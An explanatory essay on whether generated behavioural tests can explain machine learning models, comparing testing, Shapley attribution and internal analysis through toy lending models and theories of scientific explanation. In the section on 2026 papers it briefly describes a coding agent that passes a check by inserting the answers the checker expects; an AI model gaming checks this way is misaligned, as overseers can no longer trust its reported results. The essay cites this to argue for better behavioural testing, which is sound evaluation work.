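# Whether generated behavioural tests can explain machine learning models

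## Tests, feature attribution and internal analysis

A machine learning model is a computer program that uses numbers fitted to data instead of rules written by a programmer. Lending models, image classifiers and chatbots are examples. People who build, use or regulate these models often want to know why a model gave a particular output, but there are no written rules to look up. The field that studies this question is called interpretability or explainable AI.

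Researchers try to explain machine learning models in three main ways. Testing gives the model chosen inputs and records its outputs. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its influence on one output. Internal analysis covers any method that reads or changes the numbers inside the model to learn how it computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes testing as fast, cheap and easy to scale. Programs and language models can now write thousands of tests, which raises the question of whether the results explain a model or only describe what it does.

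The target model is the model to be explained. A behavioural test is an input to the target model together with the model's output. The tester may state beforehand what the output should be, but need not. A generated test is a behavioural test that a program or another model wrote, rather than one a person wrote or collected from ordinary use.

### Testing two lenders

Suppose two banks use models that see only two facts about an applicant: whether the income is high and whether the credit record is clean. Lender A approves applicants who have both. Lender B approves applicants who have either. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, their decisions are these:

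| Applicant | Lender A (both needed) | Lender B (either will do) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 1 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with a high income and a clean record gets a loan from either bank. To find out why, a tester can make a counterfactual edit, which changes one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes. Lower the income and keep the clean record: lender A now refuses and lender B still approves. Restore the income and spoil the record, and the same thing happens. For lender A each strength was necessary, and for lender B neither was. An applicant who is about to take a pay cut has good reason to care about the difference. (One edit is already enough to tell A from B. The other rules out a lender that looks at income alone.)

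### The Shapley value

The best-known scheme for feature attribution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Applied to a model, the features of the input are the partners and the output is what they share. One version, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, needs a baseline: a comparison input whose values stand for the absence of each feature. Start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to the applicant's values, in random order, and note how far the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders. For $n$ features,

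$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to the plain average of two output changes, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*.

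Take the applicant with both strengths, and as baseline an applicant with neither. Income may switch first, while the record is still bad, or second, when the record is already clean:

- Lender A: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- Lender B: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The same arithmetic gives the record ½. So this applicant's attribution is half income and half record at both banks, although they follow different rules.

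A different way of averaging would still give both banks the same scores. Sundararajan and Najmi list several desirable properties of an attribution method. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the model. Income and record are interchangeable at both banks, and the difference in output is 1 at both, so any method with these two properties must give each feature a score of ½. Integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from baseline to input, gives the same scores if lender A is written as *xy* and lender B as *x* + *y* − *xy*. Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on formulas of this form.

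The averaging loses the order of events. Income moved the output only once the record was clean at lender A, and only while it was not clean at lender B. An interaction score recovers this difference. It is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for lender A and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for lender B. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports how well the sign of interaction scores identifies AND and OR rules in six decision models. Scores based on the models' probabilities identified every AND rule and 87.7 per cent of the OR rules with two triggers. Scores based on log-odds, which stretch out the probabilities near 0 and 1, raised the OR figure to 97.5 per cent but lowered the AND figure to 91.1 per cent. The better scale therefore depends on whether the rule is AND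 or OR, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

Single scores are also ambiguous outside toy examples. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) labelled features by how they acted in particular predictions, then tried to recover each label from the Shapley value alone. Accuracy was 37 per cent, worse than the 47 per cent from always guessing the most common label. Also using the feature's separate main and interaction effects raised accuracy to 76 per cent.

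*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the scores are also highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, and that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. If the baseline is an applicant with a high income and a bad record, income is the same in baseline and applicant, so it scores 0 at both lenders. The record scores 1 at lender A and 0 at lender B, which approves the baseline applicant anyway. The two lenders' scores no longer tie, because comparing the applicant with this baseline is equivalent to the counterfactual edit that changes the record from good to bad.

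Other versions of the Shapley value do not use a single baseline. One sets $v(S)$ to the model's average output over people in the data who have the same values as the applicant for the features in $S$. A feature that the model ignores can then receive a nonzero score because it is correlated with a feature that the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features were not in the formula but still received nonzero scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses their advice to name the version when publishing Shapley scores.

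### Looking inside the model

Lender C looks up each applicant in a stored table of lender A's decisions and returns the decision listed there. No test on these four inputs can distinguish A from C, and neither can a Shapley score, which depends only on outputs. Such methods are called black-box because they use only the target model's inputs and outputs. They include plain testing and widely used attribution methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which run the model on many altered inputs. White-box methods also use the model's internals.

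The three lenders could be very small neural networks. Lender A has one internal unit, which adds the two features (each 0 or 1) and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5. Lender B has the same unit with a threshold of 0.5. Lender C has four units, one for each row of its table. Anyone who opens the models can see this and confirm it by editing them. Lowering one threshold turns lender A into lender B, whereas an engineer would have to rewrite two rows to make lender C behave like lender B. The difference matters when the inputs change. If the bank introduces a middle income band with the value 0.6, lender A approves an applicant in that band with a clean record, because the sum is 1.6. Lender C has no row for that applicant. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that two large models can match on every input and output while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle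 shortcuts.

Internal analysis examines a network's weights, the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular input to produce an output. Lender A's threshold is a weight, and the sum of 2 for the applicant with both strengths is an activation. In a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, each layer adds its results to a long list of activations that later layers take as input. Researchers can record these numbers, or overwrite some of them and see how this affects the output.

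Raw activations are hard to read, partly because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations in a more legible form. Its encoder turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises $\|h-D(z)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of $z$, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable concept, which researchers identify from the texts that activate it most. Researchers also call these entries features, but they are different from the input features that attribution scores. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the autoencoder's features may have no causal role in the model.

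A circuit is a part of the network's computation that produces some behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components such as neurons or autoencoder features, and whose edges show how information flows between them. Lender A's circuit consists of two inputs, one unit and an output. A standard example in language models is the induction head circuit, in which two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) together pick up patterns from the prompt. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off parts of it or replace their activations, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Most current methods find the circuit behind a single output token, which is a word or piece of a word. Barez and colleagues regard behaviour that unfolds over a long answer as much harder to trace.

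The individual parts of language models now look more readable than many researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire wrote short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But there are many parts to explain, and larger models can need more of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions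 almost unchanged. Explaining a whole behaviour therefore still takes a lot of work, and the explanation is often incomplete, according to Barez and colleagues.

### What an explanation can get right

A local explanation, such as "half income, half record", covers a model's output for one input. A global explanation, such as "approves when both conditions hold", covers the model's behaviour as a whole. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes how to build a global score by averaging local scores over the inputs the model is likely to receive. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common and the baseline is again the applicant with neither strength, income's average score is 1/8 at lender A and 3/8 at lender B. The average is higher at lender B because that lender also approves the applicant who has only a high income, for whom income scores the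 full 1.

A surrogate is a simple rule, equation or program that someone fits to the target model's outputs and offers as a description of that model. A tester who sees lender A's four decisions and writes "approve if both hold" has made a surrogate. The same rule fits lender C equally well, and in this case two standards for explanations give different results.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determines the model's output. The sentence is faithful to lender A but misdescribes lender C, where the stored rows determine the output. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict the model's outputs on changed inputs. The sentence does this perfectly for both lenders, as long as the inputs stay within the table. "Half income, half record" does it badly, since a person who knows only that cannot predict what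 will happen if the income falls. Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability, since hardly anyone could predict an output from a complete printout of a large network's weights, even though it leaves nothing out.

Plausibility is a weak standard for explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

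It is difficult to score an explanation of a real model for faithfulness because nobody knows the model's true rule. Experimenters therefore use planted behaviour, a rule or habit that they deliberately train into a model so that they know the right explanation in advance. For example, they might train a lending model to refuse everyone whose surname begins with Q, then see whether an investigator discovers the rule. Uplift is the gain in an investigator's success from adding a tool to what the investigator already had. If investigators find the surname rule in four models out of ten by testing alone, and in six out of ten with an attribution tool as well, the tool's uplift is two in ten. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which tools for reading activations gave AI agents no uplift over transcripts alone at predicting what a model would do in changed circumstances.

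### Three claims about tests

The claim that generated tests can explain a model may mean that the test results are themselves an explanation. Lender A's full test results have four rows and are identical to the table inside lender C. The same table is therefore lender C's mechanism and a perfect record of lender A's behaviour. Whether such a record explains anything depends on one's theory of explanation. Barez and colleagues take the stricter view that behavioural evaluation shows what a model does without explaining how. Full results can also be too long to help. A lender with twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible applicants, and nobody would understand it by reading its decision on each one.

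A more modest claim is that test results are evidence that someone uses to build an explanation. On this view, the explanation is the sentence "both conditions must hold", and the four results support it as observations support a hypothesis. The explanation then depends on an inference from the results, which can be wrong. In Lender C's case, a lookup table would produce the same results that suggest a rule.

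Tests can also check an explanation that came from another source, such as an attribution score, a circuit or the model's own account of itself. If an analyst reads lender A's threshold of 1.5 and concludes that both strengths are necessary, they can predict a refusal when the income drops and then run that test. An approval would show that the analyst had misread the model, while a refusal would be consistent with their reading and with any other that predicts the same decision. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural evaluation helps to validate mechanistic findings, and that odd behaviour can prompt an internal investigation.

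A person can accept that tests check explanations and still deny that a set of test results is itself an explanation. This disagreement is largely philosophical, and no experiment on lenders A and C would settle it. Experiments with planted behaviour can measure how often people or programs infer the right rule from test results, and how often tests catch a wrong rule.

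## Does a set of test results count as an explanation?

A list of test results may count as an explanation under some theories of explanation but not others, because the theories disagree about what makes a description explanatory. Most of them accept that claims can be true, precise and well supported and still be mere description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide, which can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything about it.

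*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) gives an example that helps compare test results with explanations. A bank's model refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. It would approve him if he earned $35,000 and nothing else changed. A tester who submits both applications has two results, a refusal and an approval, while Mr Jones wants to know why he was refused.

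### Laws

The modern discussion began with the covering-law model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On their view, an explanation is an argument that shows an event was to be expected. Its conclusion describes the event and follows logically from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity explain where Mars will be on a later date.

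Mr Jones's two results contain no law. The approval at $35,000 implies nothing about what happens at $32,000, and inferring the refusal at $32,000 from itself only restates it. To derive the refusal, the tester needs Mr Jones's details and a general premise, such as "the model refuses every 45-year-old graduate who earns less than $35,000".

It is harder to settle whether that premise is a law. Hempel contrasted two true generalisations. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" is true by coincidence, and sitting on the board does not explain anyone's baldness. A sentence that only summarises past tests is like the second. The premise about the bank's model is better if it also holds for applicants outside the tests. But it still mentions a particular model, and Hempel's laws mention no particulars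 and have no exceptions. Biologists face the same difficulty when they use Mendel's law of segregation in explanations, because it has exceptions. The philosopher James Woodward concludes that such generalisations can explain without being laws. Something like this has to be right for machine learning, because applying Hempel's requirements strictly would rule out every explanation of a particular model, including one taken from its weights.

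Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Hempel allowed for statistical explanations, in which the premises make the event highly probable. If a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request 95 times in 100, that rate could explain a refusal, but not one of the five times it answers.

A more serious problem for Hempel is that irrelevant facts can satisfy his conditions. White and Garcez repeat a well-known counterexample: every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, John Jones regularly takes them, and so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The same problem arises with the loan model. If it refuses every 45-year-old graduate who earns less than $35,000, it also refuses every such graduate who owns a cat. If Mr Jones owns a cat, his refusal follows from the sentence about cat owners. A test can show that the cat is irrelevant,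 because the model still refuses him without it. Testing can therefore separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones, which Hempel's conditions cannot do.

### Interventions

Woodward made changes of this kind the centre of his own theory, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He defines an ideal intervention on a variable $X$, with respect to an outcome $Y$, by means of a switch $I$. As White and Garcez summarise it, four things hold when the switch is on:

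1. $I$ alone determines the value of $X$.
2. The usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it.
3. $I$ changes $Y$, if at all, only by changing $X$.
4. $I$ does not alter how $Y$ depends on causes that lie off the path from $X$ to $Y$.

Medical researchers work hard to approach these conditions, but someone testing a loan model can meet them with almost no effort. Typing 35,000 into the income field sets the income regardless of what Mr Jones's employer pays him, and it affects the decision only through that income. His age and education stay the same, and so do the model's weights. Edits to free text meet the conditions less well, because making an angry letter polite changes many words at once, and any of them might affect the output.

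Woodward also states what a minimal explanation needs. To explain why $Y$ has the value $y$, one gives a generalisation $G$ that relates changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$, and states that $X$ has the value $x$. Three conditions apply:

- The explanation and the statement of what happened are both true, or nearly so.
- According to $G$, $Y$ takes the value $y$ when an intervention sets $X$ to $x$.
- Some intervention would change $X$ to another value $x'$, for which $G$ correctly gives a value of $Y$ different from $y$.

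For Mr Jones, $X$ is income and $G$ might be "the model approves 45-year-old graduates from $35,000 upwards and refuses them below that". This rule matches the two test results, a refusal at $32,000 and an approval at $35,000. If it is also roughly true at untested incomes, the rule and Mr Jones's income together make a minimal explanation. The test results alone do not, because they don't include $G$.

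A defender of bare test results could reply that two results already amount to a tiny $G$ covering only the incomes $32,000 and $35,000. Woodward counts a relationship as causal if it holds under at least one intervention that changes the outcome, as this one does. White and Garcez nearly concede this when they call such cases "at best, shallow causal explanations". They object to how much a shallow explanation leaves out.

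### What a single flipped case leaves out

White and Garcez begin with Tim Miller's 2018 review of more than 250 papers on explanation. Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened instead of another. Mr Jones wants to know why the model refused him instead of approving him. Many methods provide what White and Garcez call a counterfactual instance, a similar application that gets the other decision. For Mr Jones, this is the application with an income of $35,000.

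White and Garcez then adopt Woodward's theory as the standard for a good answer. The values of an applicant's features cause the model's prediction, so an explanation must contain an approximately true equation that links features to prediction, along with counterfactual instances that the equation supports. An instance alone does not show how much each cause matters, the shape of its effect or how the causes interact, and it may miss some important causes. For example, it does not show whether Mr Jones's salary has no effect until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They add that physicists would look for the governing equation rather than settle for a list of instances.

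Three invented models illustrate the gap. The Threshold model approves anyone who earns at least $35,000. The MBA model does the same but also approves applicants who earn $34,000 and are taking an MBA. The Age model gives one point for each $1,000 of income, adds half a point for each year of age above 45 or subtracts half a point for each year below, and approves anyone with at least 35 points.

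| Application | Threshold model | MBA model | Age model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000, age 45, graduate | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| $35,000, age 45, graduate | approves | approves | approves |
| $34,000, age 45, taking an MBA | refuses | approves | refuses |
| $34,000, age 47, graduate | refuses | refuses | approves |

Mr Jones's two results fit all three models, but his prospects differ between them. Under the MBA model, he could enrol on a course and ask for a smaller rise. Under the Age model, the smaller rise would be enough in two years' time.

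The table also shows why the argument is weak against testing in general, since two more tests are enough to tell these three models apart. White and Garcez object to flipped cases presented on their own, and their own method, CLEAR, fits its equation to the target model's outputs on altered inputs. Many well-chosen tests plus a stated rule would therefore satisfy them, if the rule is approximately true for applicants similar to Mr Jones. By this standard, an equation taken from the model's weights is better only if it is more accurate.

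Tests with no stated rule are a harder case. If a model accepts a limited number of different applications, a tester could in principle run them all. Anyone could calculate the size and shape of every effect and interaction from the complete table of results. The table would also support claims about what would have happened, since a fixed model that does not choose at random always treats the same application the same way. White and Garcez's complaint about missing information therefore does not apply to a complete table, which leaves only the complaint that nobody could read it. Testers of real models cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so they need a rule that goes beyond the results.

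### What a refused applicant needs

The idea of explaining a model's decision with a flipped case comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. White and Garcez describe the proposal as meant mainly for the person whose data the model uses. It aims to help that person understand the decision and to tell them what they would have to change to get a different one. The explanation lists some variables with their actual values, then gives other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues do not offer it as an approximation of the algorithm or a ranking of the features.

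There are good reasons to count test results as an explanation. Mr Jones has little use for an equation with interaction terms, and the model's treatment of 20-year-olds does not concern him. If the statement about $35,000 reports an actual run of the model, it is certain to be right about that input, whereas a fitted equation might not be. The bank can also give him the statement without revealing how the model works.

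In a similar argument among philosophers, Michael Scriven claimed in 1962 that a knee hitting a desk explains why the inkwell on it tipped over, even if nobody mentions a law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knee *caused* the spill is tacitly claiming that such knocks are regularly connected with such spills. "The model refused you because you earn $32,000" can be read the same way. It may be all Mr Jones needs to hear, but it relies on a regularity that someone at the bank ought to be able to state.

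White and Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues borrowed their format from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which knowing something may require that you would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues gave no argument that a condition on knowledge would also make a good form of explanation. In 2021, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera raised a separate problem with using the tests to tell people what to change. A test changes the income and holds everything else constant, but in life a change in income usually brings other changes. If Mr Jones moves to a better-paid job, he will have spent less time with his current employer, and a model that uses length of employment may count this against him. Good advice would require a causal model of his circumstances. Usually nobody has one, and analysing the internals of the bank's model would not provide it.

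The two sides are fairly close on how to present an explanation. White and Garcez accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for most customers. They suggest that a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactual instances might be enough for a bank customer.

The European Union's highest court has considered the same issue. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. According to the full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This is much like telling an applicant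 to lender A or B that income and record each counted for half of the decision. According to the referring Austrian court, the score she received even suggested very good credit.

The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this kind, the national court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

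This substantially supports Wachter and colleagues, with some limits. By saying "could", the Court left the decision to the national court. Telling someone *how far* a change would have mattered also seems to involve more than one flipped case. The phrase "actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a clear but false account would fail. The Court added that the company must explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had reported to her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. Those scores would have served as tests of the company's explanation.

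### The question being asked

The Court judged explanations by whether they let a person contest a decision. An engineer repairing the same model would judge them differently. Pragmatic theories of explanation, notably Bas van Fraassen's, treat this dependence on the asker as part of what an explanation is. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, hold that an explanation's success generally depends on the aims of the people giving and receiving it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the point to analysis of a network's internals, where the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on whether that reader wants to make crude changes, guarantee performance or satisfy scientific curiosity.

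On this view, whether test results explain anything depends on the question. If Mr Jones asks why the model refused him when it might have approved him, the pair of results is at least the start of an answer. If he asks why it refused him and approved his neighbour, the tester has to swap their details one at a time. If an engineer asks why the cut-off is $35,000 and not $30,000, no test of the finished model will help, because the cut-off results from how the bank trained it.

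Boge and Mosig give an example from particle physics. Researchers suspected that a neural network had learned certain physical quantities on its own. Adding those quantities to the data hardly improved its performance, while removing the information about them ruined it. This was good evidence of what information the network used, but not of how it acquired or stored that information.

Pragmatic theories differ in how much they leave to the asker. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, reserve the label "thoroughgoing" for theories in which context still has an influence after someone has spelled it out. On a milder theory, once Mr Jones has said which contrast he means, it is an objective matter whether the results explain the refusal, and Woodward's conditions can decide it. The milder theory seems better suited to models, because "equal weighting" would have been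 a bad explanation of a customer's score if the company had calculated it some other way, even if she had been content with that explanation.

### Mechanisms

Test results alone cannot meet the standard that mechanistic theories set for explanation. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who wrote one of the founding papers in 2000, describe a mechanism as entities engaged in activities such as pushing or attracting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), they and similar theorists hold that explaining an outcome means describing the organised parts that produce it, often step by step. On this view, a correct statement of how inputs affect outputs is not enough. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Similarly, test results from a loan model, or a rule fitted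 to those results, can show how inputs affect the model's decisions without showing how the model produces them.

The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig retell, shows why knowing the mechanism can matter. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave sailors a daily ration. For more than a century the remedy sometimes failed because suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody understood these failures until researchers identified vitamin C as the active substance in the 1930s. Lind's trial was sound, but it did not show which changes to the remedy would be harmless. More trials might have shown this if someone had thought to compare boiled juice with fresh, and people who know the mechanism can tell which comparisons to make.

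Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules involved, so Craver regards it as a "mechanism sketch". Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In Michael Strevens's theory, an explanation starts with every physical influence on an event and then leaves out whatever made no difference to whether the event happened. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, would omit the exact path of each splinter.

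Strevens does not allow one explanation to cover very different physical processes, such as a rock and a sonic boom, merely because both break windows. This limits when his account can justify replacing a network's many calculations with a short rule. "Approve if both hold" is true of lender A, which adds up the features and applies a threshold, and of lender C, which looks up a stored answer. A rule that fits both lenders probably leaves out too much for Strevens.

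Researchers who do internal analysis have written the mechanistic standard into their definitions of explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports a definition on which a valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, yield testable predictions and trace a continuous causal chain rather than state a correlation or general law. A surrogate fitted to test results makes testable predictions but refers to nothing inside the model and traces no causal chain, so it does not count as mechanistic interpretability. It could still be an explanation of another kind, since the definition covers only one.

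Internal analysis does not always meet the standard either. Barez and colleagues point out that an analyst may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris and show that it affects the output, but miss other pathways that contribute to the same behaviour. The analyst then cannot easily tell whether the component is sufficient or is one of several mechanisms working together. White and Garcez make a similar complaint about flipped cases, which can also identify a real cause and leave out others.

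### Fitting only what can be observed

Van Fraassen also holds a view about the aim of science, constructive empiricism, that is much more favourable to test results. On this view, a theory should be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what people can observe. Scientists who accept a theory need not believe its claims about things they cannot observe. If two theories fit equally well, scientists may choose the more useful one.

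*Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies this to black-box models. A good theory of a model must agree with every output seen so far, predict new outputs well enough for its user, and be easy to revise when it gets one wrong. Their program, CoBoT, builds such a theory out of boxes, each assigning a range of inputs to one class. They tried it on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 examples, the program had produced 72 boxes, which correctly predicted the network's output for 87 per cent of new examples. A different setting raised this to 98 per cent.

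Yet Müller and colleagues wanted more than matching outputs, because several different rule systems can fit the same outputs and they saw no reason to believe that an arbitrary one reflected the model's actual reasoning. They therefore used feature attribution to choose which features each box could mention. The result depended heavily on the attribution method. On a set of breast cancer data, LIME gave no feature a positive score in 56 per cent of the examples, and the boxes predicted at most 47 per cent of new outputs. With integrated gradients, the boxes predicted up to 98 per cent. Müller and colleagues treat the choice between methods as a practical one, in keeping with van Fraassen. But LIME uses only outputs, so it cannot establish that the boxes match what happens inside the model.

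Constructive empiricism also fits some models better than others. Müller and colleagues call a black box's true reasoning unobservable, which is true in practice for an outsider who can only send inputs to a company's model. But the company's own engineers can open the file and record every activation. The internals are observable to them, so a theory that fits only the outputs leaves out most of the data. A rule that treats lenders A and C alike is therefore adequate for the outsider but not for the engineer.

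### The dispute in 2026

Three papers from 2026 discuss how behaviour relates to mechanism. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for more testing of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. One coding agent may fix a bug properly while another inserts the answers that the checking program expects, and both pass the check. It is therefore worth recording an agent's whole sequence of actions.

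They let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent $\pi$, and $\phi(\pi)$ a property of interest, such as its strategy. The score does not identify the property if two agents have equal scores but different values of $\phi$. They define a behavioural test as a measurement $B$, derived from the agents' actions, that gives different results for any two agents that differ in the property, even if their scores are equal.

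In robotics, for example, simple controllers that ignore their sensors can compete with learned ones on standard walking tasks. Adding noise to the sensors makes the learned controllers do much worse, while the simple ones keep working.

This definition works for properties that affect behaviour somewhere. If $\phi$ is "uses a stored table", no $B$ can separate lenders A and C on the inputs they both accept. Cherep and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They criticise judging agents by scores alone, and they call internal analysis complementary because tests can find a pattern and internal analysis can show how the model produces it. One lesson they take from the history of behaviourism is that studying only inputs and outputs limits the understanding of behaviour.

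Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) emphasise mechanism in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, because a brittle shortcut can produce the same behaviour as sound computation. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A particular neuron causes the model to use the masculine form when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male". The training data cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a male nurse could, because the neuron should fire only if it represents "male". Even a claim about a single neuron can therefore depend on choosing the right test input.

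Lee and colleagues want internal explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of methods and found none that yet meets all three requirements. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. In one case Lee and colleagues cite, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in text formatted as chat, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper makes a good case that identical behaviour can hide a difference worth knowing about, but its ratings also mean that we cannot rely on current internal methods to find that difference.

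Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical of internal analysis, at least when researchers use it to look for beliefs, desires and intentions. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether, for instance, a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the model may believe the sentence, or it may merely accept it, as a lawyer accepts a client's story for the purposes of a trial. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the stakes and the setting, which changes acceptance but should not change belief. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make this distinction. They want researchers to observe behaviour in many settings first and use the findings to guide internal analysis.

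Their standard for those observations is the severe test, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Suppose the hypothesis is that Mr Jones's bank considers only income. His approval at $35,000 is a weak test of this, because the MBA model and the Age model would approve him too. Submitting $34,000 with an MBA would severely test the hypothesis against the MBA model, but wouldn't test it against the Age model. Severity therefore depends on which rival explanations the tester has thought of.

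Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which language models gave their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models read or debated about the subject. Friedman and Duede regard modest, setting-by-setting conclusions as a strength of their approach. But such conclusions are a limitation for anyone who wants to know what a model will do in an untested setting, which is where knowing the mechanism would help most.

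Researchers who study a model's internals can adopt the same standard. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) had already asked them to consider how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, and suggested finding out by trying the method on systems whose design is known.

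## What a finite number of tests can establish

A severe test eliminates the rival explanations that a tester has thought of, but many others remain. Suppose a lending model uses ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are 1,024 possible applicants, and any assignment of approvals and refusals to them is a possible rule. After a tester tries 300 of them, 724 remain, and $2^{724}$ rules agree with every result. For each untested applicant, half of these rules approve and half refuse, so the results alone give no reason to expect one decision over the other. To conclude anything about the untested applicants, the tester also has to assume something about the model, such as that its rule is simple, or choose the tests in a way that supports a statistical conclusion.

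### Machines with hidden states

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what tests can establish about machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the tester sees only an output that depends on the state. For example, a tester might press a button on a box 100 times and see a lamp light every time. A box that counts the presses and stays dark from the 101st onwards would give the same results. But counting that far takes more than 100 states, so a tester who knows that the box has at most 50 can rule out this possibility.

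If two machines have at most $N$ states each and differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most $2N-1$ inputs will show the difference. A tester who knows $N$ can therefore identify the machine's behaviour by trying every sequence of that length, returning the machine to its starting state each time. For ten states and two buttons, that means $2^{19}$ sequences, or 524,288. Without a limit on $N$, no finite number of tests is enough, because a larger machine could behave identically in every test and differently on a longer sequence.

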